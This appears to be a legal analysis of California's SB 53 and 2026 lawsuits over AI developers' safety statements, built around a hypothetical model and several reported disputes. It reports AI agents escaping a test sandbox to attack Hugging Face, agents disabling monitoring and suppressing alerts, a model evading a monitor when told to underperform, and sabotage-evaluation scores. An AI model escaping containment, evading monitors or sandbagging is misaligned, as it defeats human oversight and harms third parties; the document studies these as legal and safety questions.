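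Vague wording can also violate SB 53, which forbids misleading statements as well as false ones. Suppose the system card states that "our cyber testing gave no cause for concern", and the attorney general finds a memo showing that the release committee was concerned about the four successes. The statement would plainly be misleading, even though it contains no number. However, a court might treat some vaguer reassurances as puffery, and no court has yet ruled on whether that defence applies to SB 53.

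The reply applies only to what the law requires developers to publish. Nobody has to discuss catastrophic risk in an interview or a blog post, so the bans still give companies a reason to avoid the subject there. Smaller frontier developers can also leave it out of their transparency reports.

Publication duties may also face court challenges. Pao and colleagues report that xAI asked a federal judge to suspend another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The judge refused in March 2026, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The ruling didn't settle whether AB 2013 is valid, and xAI appealed.

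#### A report with nothing to check

SB 53 does not specify how a developer must assess its models, which weakens the duty to publish. The legislative committee acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Stanford Law School objects that the law does not define an adequate assessment, require any particular tests, or forbid releasing a model that fails them.

A developer could therefore write a framework in which experts "consider all relevant evidence" about cyber risk and decide whether it is "acceptable". The report for Model M might then read:

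> We assessed Model M's cyber capabilities in accordance with our framework. Our experts concluded that the risk was acceptable. No outside evaluators took part.

The attorney general could argue that this has too little detail to count as a summary of results. But each sentence could be true, and none describes a test that an outsider could repeat. The version with ten attempts, a 10% threshold and a stated set of tools would be much more useful and much easier to challenge.

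SB 53 also lets developers weaken their frameworks. For example, a company can replace "we will report every test run" with "we will report the runs we consider most informative" if it publishes a justification within 30 days. From then on it has to follow only the new version, so the strictness of the ban on false statements about compliance depends on what the company chose to promise.

This reply seems right about what the law permits, but it doesn't show that developers have become vaguer. OpenAI published exact scores and warning levels for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic still publishes long system cards. These companies may value a reputation for openness more than they fear a $1 million penalty, but nobody can see what they would have published without the law. A researcher could test for a change by grading system cards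 from before and after January 2026 against the STREAM reporting standard. A fall in the scores would support the vagueness argument, though other changes in the industry could also explain it.

A higher maximum penalty would do more to deter lies, but it would also give honest developers a stronger reason to avoid stating numbers. With a $10 million penalty, the expected cost of the precise claim in the earlier example would rise from $200,000 to $650,000. Raising the maximum makes most sense if the law also specifies what developers must measure and report.

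#### California's proposals of November 2026

The state is considering such standards. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to require independent verification of the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report appeared on 16 November. Its central proposal is that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

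Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report also suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies wouldn't choose who checks them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

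If the state prescribed a minimum number of attempts, Model M's developer could no longer rely on ten. If an outside organisation ran the tests, the developer would also have less chance to omit an unwelcome run. But a fixed procedure can become outdated as models improve, so somebody would have to revise it often. Neither requirement is binding now, and legislators, who return on 7 December, would have to pass a new law to make it so.

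### When state disclosures contradict statements to investors

A company may describe the same model differently to regulators, customers and shareholders. Pao and colleagues say this creates a "dual misrepresentation risk", because the company could face one case under an AI statute and another under securities or consumer law.

The lawsuit over Cruise's self-driving cars shows how a company's mandatory reports to regulators can be used to challenge its public statements. After an accident in San Francisco, Cruise suggested publicly that its car had stopped on impact, but federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. The public learned the full account only after California suspended Cruise's permit. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found the differences sufficient to allege that the statements were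 false and that Cruise knew it.

SB 53 could produce similar evidence about Model M. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Suppose the developer's staff use Model M to maintain the company's network, and the developer mentions the four successes in an October summary. If the chief executive told investors in November that "none of our tests has found that Model M can attack a network", the summary would contradict that statement. It would also be evidence that people in the company knew about the run and thought it worth reporting.

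SB 53 exempts the summary from the state's public-records law, so investors could not get it through a records request. They might see it only after their case survived a motion to dismiss, or if the state used it in a public case of its own.

Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly reports summarising anonymised internal warnings about catastrophic risk. An executive who received such a report would find it harder to claim that he had never heard of a risk it described. The report wouldn't prove that the warning was correct or that he believed it.

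Two statements about a safety system can contradict each other because they differ on its scope, even when both speakers are trying to be accurate. In an example from Pao and colleagues, a transparency report describes an incident-reporting system that covers one family of models, while the chief executive tells investors that it covers every AI system customers build on those models.

A company may also express less confidence to investors than to customers, because securities law encourages it to warn investors about what might go wrong, while customers want reassurance. If Model M's developer warned shareholders that its tests "have missed serious cyber capabilities", but its system card expressed full confidence in the same tests, the attorney general could cite the warning as evidence against the system card's claim.

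Companies can reduce the risk by making their statements vaguer or by checking each one against the evidence. Pao and colleagues' advice to use nontechnical language encourages vagueness, but they also tell companies to give each term one meaning in all their documents and to record the factual basis for every AI claim before making it. If Model M's developer had recorded the factual basis for the claims in its system card, it would have had to look for the results of other runs, and would probably have found the four successes before publication.

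## Disputed safety statements of 2026, tested step by step

In 2026, critics accused OpenAI three times of breaking its own safety rules. California then sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about how carefully it tests its models. No court has ruled on these accusations, and OpenAI says it complies with the law. None of the disputed statements is as precise as the claim about Model M, so each test starts by finding the exact words in dispute and working out what would make them false.

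### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed the release had violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

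OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber capability. These safeguards aim to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project interprets the rule as covering every model at that level. It said OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards in place when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

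OpenAI reads the same rule more narrowly. It wrote in the model's system card that it needs the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was an attempt to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

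OpenAI said publicly that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A court would probably treat this as an opinion, but it depends on the more testable claim that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model. That claim is true only if the rule requires both features and GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project can refute it by disproving either condition.

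Anyone can examine the first point by reading the version of the framework in force on the release date. OpenAI's admission that the rule was ambiguous helps its case, because a narrow reading of an unclear rule is easier to defend. But the ambiguity also meant that readers could not reliably tell how narrow the rule was until OpenAI published the system card. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

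OpenAI holds most of the evidence on the second point. The company said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, which is consistent with this. But the Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that the new model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve without reaching the level that matters, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure that level, so it is hard to name a result that would prove the company wrong.

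OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this definitively. The difference may be reasonable, because the model passed all three cyber tests and, according to OpenAI, did not show enough autonomy in the substitute autonomy tests. A cautious developer could still have applied the safeguards until it had a better test of autonomy.

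Another part of the system card supports such caution. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told a near-final version of the model to sabotage another model, for example by inserting a hidden weakness. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It was following instructions, so the score does not show that it would sabotage anything unprompted. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, but warned that gains in sabotage ability "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI had used an argument of this kind to justify leaving out the safeguards.

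The accusation is specific enough to answer because it identifies the model, the release, the rule and the missing safeguards. Outsiders could not see which protections OpenAI used internally, but the company replied that it did not need the ones named in the accusation. The best evidence of what OpenAI knew would be messages written before the release. If staff already understood the rule to require both features, OpenAI's claim of compliance looks sincere. If they first thought of that reading after noticing the missing safeguards, the claim looks like an excuse. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework itself.

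The omission would probably be material to a safety regulator, because these safeguards exist to catch a model that its developer can't trust. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents, according to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It said its AI had used stolen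 credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest level of cyber capability, includes the ability to create zero-day exploits, which are programs that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

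OpenAI had said it was treating GPT-5.6 as High, which describes only the company's own decision. Its promise to halt development is easier to test. OpenAI broke that promise if one of the models reached Critical and the company kept developing it without first specifying the safeguards. A critic has to prove both, and the attack is evidence only that a model reached Critical.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", without human help, in many important and well-defended systems. The second requires "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a model given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's highest cyber tier in nearly the same terms.

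| Requirement | Evidence from the attack |
|---|---|
| *First route:* exploits of all severity levels | The agents found at least one unknown flaw, but it is unclear whether they could exploit the most severe kinds |
| *First route:* many hardened critical systems | One attack on one company cannot establish "many" |
| *Second route:* a novel strategy, carried out from start to finish | The agents completed an attack without human direction; experts could disagree about whether the strategy was new |
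| *Second route:* a hardened target | Depends on how well Hugging Face had protected its systems |
| *Second route:* only a general goal | Depends on the agents' instructions, which OpenAI holds |

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" of the definition covered the attack. He also acknowledged a possible defence, that the words "all severity levels" might require a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. It was unclear whether the agents had exploited such a flaw. But this defence applies only to the first route, so the second gives critics a stronger case.

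California, which later sued OpenAI, calls the company's sandbox "flawed and exploitable". If critics who support the lawsuit accept that description, they must also accept that the escape was easier and is therefore weaker evidence that the models could defeat a hardened target. The strength of Hugging Face's defences is a separate question. A court could find both that OpenAI was careless and that its models had not reached Critical.

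OpenAI and Hugging Face hold most of the technical evidence. On 4 August, a group of states sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), demanding that it preserve its policies on the safety of evaluations and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. The states warned that destroying such material could lead to court sanctions. These records could show whether anyone had warned that the sandbox was too weak, and when staff first discussed whether the models were Critical.

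Calvin asked publicly whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about it, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. That was a reasonable response four days after the announcement, since applying the definition depends on details that take time to establish. It would be less reasonable if the company was still training the same models during the review.

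The experts described the attack precisely in July, but a complaint would also have to state which of the two models was Critical, by which route, and what work OpenAI did on it afterwards. What OpenAI knew after the attack matters most, because it could not have halted development in response to an ability it had not yet recognised. Materiality would be easy to show, because a Critical rating matters to the public and investors.

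The legal force of the promise is less certain. Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. To comply with SB 53, OpenAI published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which makes different promises. A plaintiff suing under SB 53 would therefore have to show that the promise to halt is part of the framework the law makes binding.

In September, OpenAI determined that another new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. Even if the unreleased system from July was an early version of Astra, that decision would not show what the system could do in July.

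### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The third accusation takes much less technical knowledge to test. Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. The *Frontier Governance Framework* divides catastrophic dangers into four categories and describes risk tiers, with Tier 3 the most serious. OpenAI had since published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and Astra, but none of the cards assigned a tier in any category.

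Anyone can check this claim by searching three public documents, and a single published tier would refute it. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers and how much readers lost without them. For some categories, Astra's system card contains similar information under another name.

| Category | Closest result for Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Critical, which has nearly the same definition as Tier 3 | Little more than the label |
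| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, which resembles Tier 2 | Any rating for radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None | A rating, although the framework defines no separate tiers here and calls OpenAI's approach exploratory |
| Loss of control | Below High in AI self-improvement | A judgment of whether Astra could evade human control |

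The gap matters most for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as an inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At Tier 2, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by someone monitoring its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being noticed, the model usually escaped the monitor, which suggests it can evade detection. But OpenAI concluded that Astra fell short of a strong mid-career research engineer. A reader can't work out the tier from these results, so OpenAI's own judgment would have been useful.

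OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. The wording of the *Frontier Governance Framework* also helps OpenAI, because the company promises to estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

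Other passages support the accusation against OpenAI. The company wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding whether to accept a risk. It also identified the document as its framework under California's law, so it would struggle to argue that the tiers are only background. Only OpenAI's internal records can show whether it assigned tiers. The dispute is about disclosure if it assigned them without publishing them, but its statement that it reviews them could be false if it never assigned any.

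OpenAI could argue that its published test results satisfy the separate duty under SB 53 to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, which can include loss of control. The attorney general could answer that a summary of an assessment should include its conclusion. This argument would be strongest for Astra, because OpenAI released it after the Hugging Face attack.

This accusation is strongest on particularity, because it identifies three documents and something missing from each. Knowledge is also simpler to assess than in the other disputes, because OpenAI knew what its system cards contained. The remaining question is whether it sincerely and reasonably thought the tiers were optional. The missing cyber tier is probably immaterial, because OpenAI had already told readers that Astra was Critical. The missing loss-of-control tier could matter to a regulator deciding whether OpenAI could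 safely test its next model.

If a court treated each system card as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing rating separately would raise the maximum to $9 million, because each of the three releases lacks three ratings, not counting harmful manipulation, which has no defined tiers.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page filing names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public and endangered it by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

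The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is based on SB 53. California could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, because the Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors rely on breaches of other statutes.

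This choice of laws suits the evidence because it avoids SB 53's good-faith exception and narrow range of subjects. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge any business statement likely to mislead the public, without having to prove that anyone lost money by relying on it.

#### The statements and the evidence against them

The complaint's introduction summarises OpenAI's assurances in the state's own words, and in that summary they range from checkable factual claims to something close to puffery. OpenAI's exact wording could change how the law treats them, since "we believe our sandboxes are secure" is easier to defend than "our sandboxes are secure".

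| Assurance | Kind of statement | Facts the state sets against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing took place with "constant oversight" | Checkable fact | OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs of an escape for weeks, and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Testing took place "under strict control" | Partly checkable; "strict" is vague, but an escaped agent is outside the company's control | OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents over 80 times |
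| Sandboxes were strong enough to prevent an escape that caused real damage | Checkable fact, unless OpenAI expressed it as a belief | The July attack, and intrusions into other organisations' systems |
| OpenAI used "robust monitoring" | Vague alone, but misleading if OpenAI knew of serious failures | OpenAI reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| OpenAI used "appropriate safeguards" throughout development | Opinion | OpenAI allegedly broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |

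None of these statements is pure puffery, though "robust" and "appropriate" come close. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a clearer example of puffery when they wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", which no test log could show to be false. The Los Angeles Times quoted the sentence in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

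The claim of "constant oversight" is the best target because a single long gap in monitoring would contradict it. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the state can show that those researchers raised the problem before OpenAI gave its assurance, it will also have good evidence of knowledge.

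The order of events matters for the other assurances too. OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitors does not by itself show that the company knew of the weakness in July. The complaint also describes intrusions into software repositories, websites and foreign government databases. International Business Times UK reports that one of them, involving non-public data on Australian government websites, took place in June, before the Hugging Face attack. But the complaint says OpenAI and others have identified such incidents since that attack, so the June date doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the intrusion at the time.

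#### What "over 80" counts

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", and says OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's Office. NPR reports that the figure is higher than any that OpenAI had disclosed publicly or that outside researchers had found on their own.

International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed each one as a cyberattack. They could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His wording makes the incidents sound more alike than they may be. To judge the number, a court would need OpenAI's definition of losing control and a list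 of the incidents with their dates and consequences.

If OpenAI had said that its agents rarely escaped, a court would also need the total number of tests, because 80 failures in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in a million would be 0.008%. The court would not need the total if OpenAI said that its agents were always under control, because one escape would make that statement false.

The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every known incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Even an official with the power to demand documents may therefore have to sue before they can fully check a safety claim.

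#### How the case fares

The core of the complaint is solid on particularity because it identifies the Hugging Face attack, the month, the target and the company's alleged failure to notice. The Kroger bread ruling suggests the court would also want the state to quote at least one assurance exactly and name an incident that contradicts it. The whole complaint is made on "information and belief", which is unsurprising because OpenAI holds most of the records.

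The state doesn't have to prove knowledge to win under the Unfair Competition Law, but it alleges knowledge repeatedly. Proof would help the state because judges consider how wilful a violation was when they set the penalty. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that it understood the general danger, but not that it knew a particular sandbox was weak.

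Materiality depends on the audience. People who use ChatGPT to write emails may not care how OpenAI contains its experimental models, so the assurances might not affect what they buy. A hospital or power company has more reason to care, because an escaped agent could attack it whether or not it is a customer. The nuisance claim better addresses this risk because it depends on whether the testing endangered the public. California could therefore win on that claim even if the court found every assurance true or too vague.

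California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. Counting each misleading message as a violation could produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

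OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to have singled the company out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have. It could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it does not answer the accusation of deception, because a company that promised constant oversight could mislead people even if its competitors did no better.

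### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman more than five months earlier, on 1 June, over the safety of a product already on sale. The case is in a state court in Highlands County, and the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Four of the counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices (Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*). In announcing the suit, the state accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

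The Florida Attorney General bases the allegations about OpenAI's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all the others on "information and belief". This division reflects the usual difficulty in challenging safety claims, which is that the evidence against them is often in the company's files.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In its lawsuit, Florida alleges that the real share was 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The two percentages may not refer to the same total. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in the meantime, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old one. A court would need to know what the 1% to 2% measures and when.

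OpenAI also gave itself four years to keep the promise. Evidence that managers never intended to supply the computing power would prove that the promise was false when OpenAI made it, but missing the target would not. Florida's fraud claim requires proof that OpenAI knew the promise was false. The state's consumer-protection law does not, but its penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

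Florida also blames the alleged misrepresentations for suicides, mass shootings and other harm. Besides proving a statement false, the state would have to connect that statement to people's use of ChatGPT, and that use to the harm. The 20% promise would be hard to connect to anyone's decision to use a chatbot, even if OpenAI broke it.

By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. They also object that it appears agreeable and compassionate to vulnerable people. Because this objection concerns the chatbot's tone rather than a published safety claim, there may be no exact sentence to compare with the facts. The states would have to show what impression the chatbot gave and why it was misleading.

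OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. One harmful conversation would not refute a statement this general. A claim such as "ChatGPT blocks 99% of requests from children for advice on self-harm" would be much easier to check, provided OpenAI defined which requests counted and how it identified children.

### Suits about conduct

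On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic and other AI developers. According to Moran's report on Anthropic's stock-market debut, they accuse the companies of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI, which AFP mentions, also concerns conduct. The province alleges that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting.

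Such cases depend less on whether any safety statement was false. If a developer announced that its new model had reached the Critical level and described the danger accurately, an investor or customer would have little reason to complain of deception. The nonprofits could still quote the announcement as evidence that the developer knew how dangerous the model was.

The plaintiffs still have to prove other things. A court may ask what legal duty the developer broke, whether the organisations themselves suffered an injury, and whether it can act on a catastrophe that has not happened. A system card could become important evidence on these questions even if everything in it is true. A test showing that a model can attack a network would help establish the danger. A record of strong safeguards would help the developer argue that it took reasonable care.
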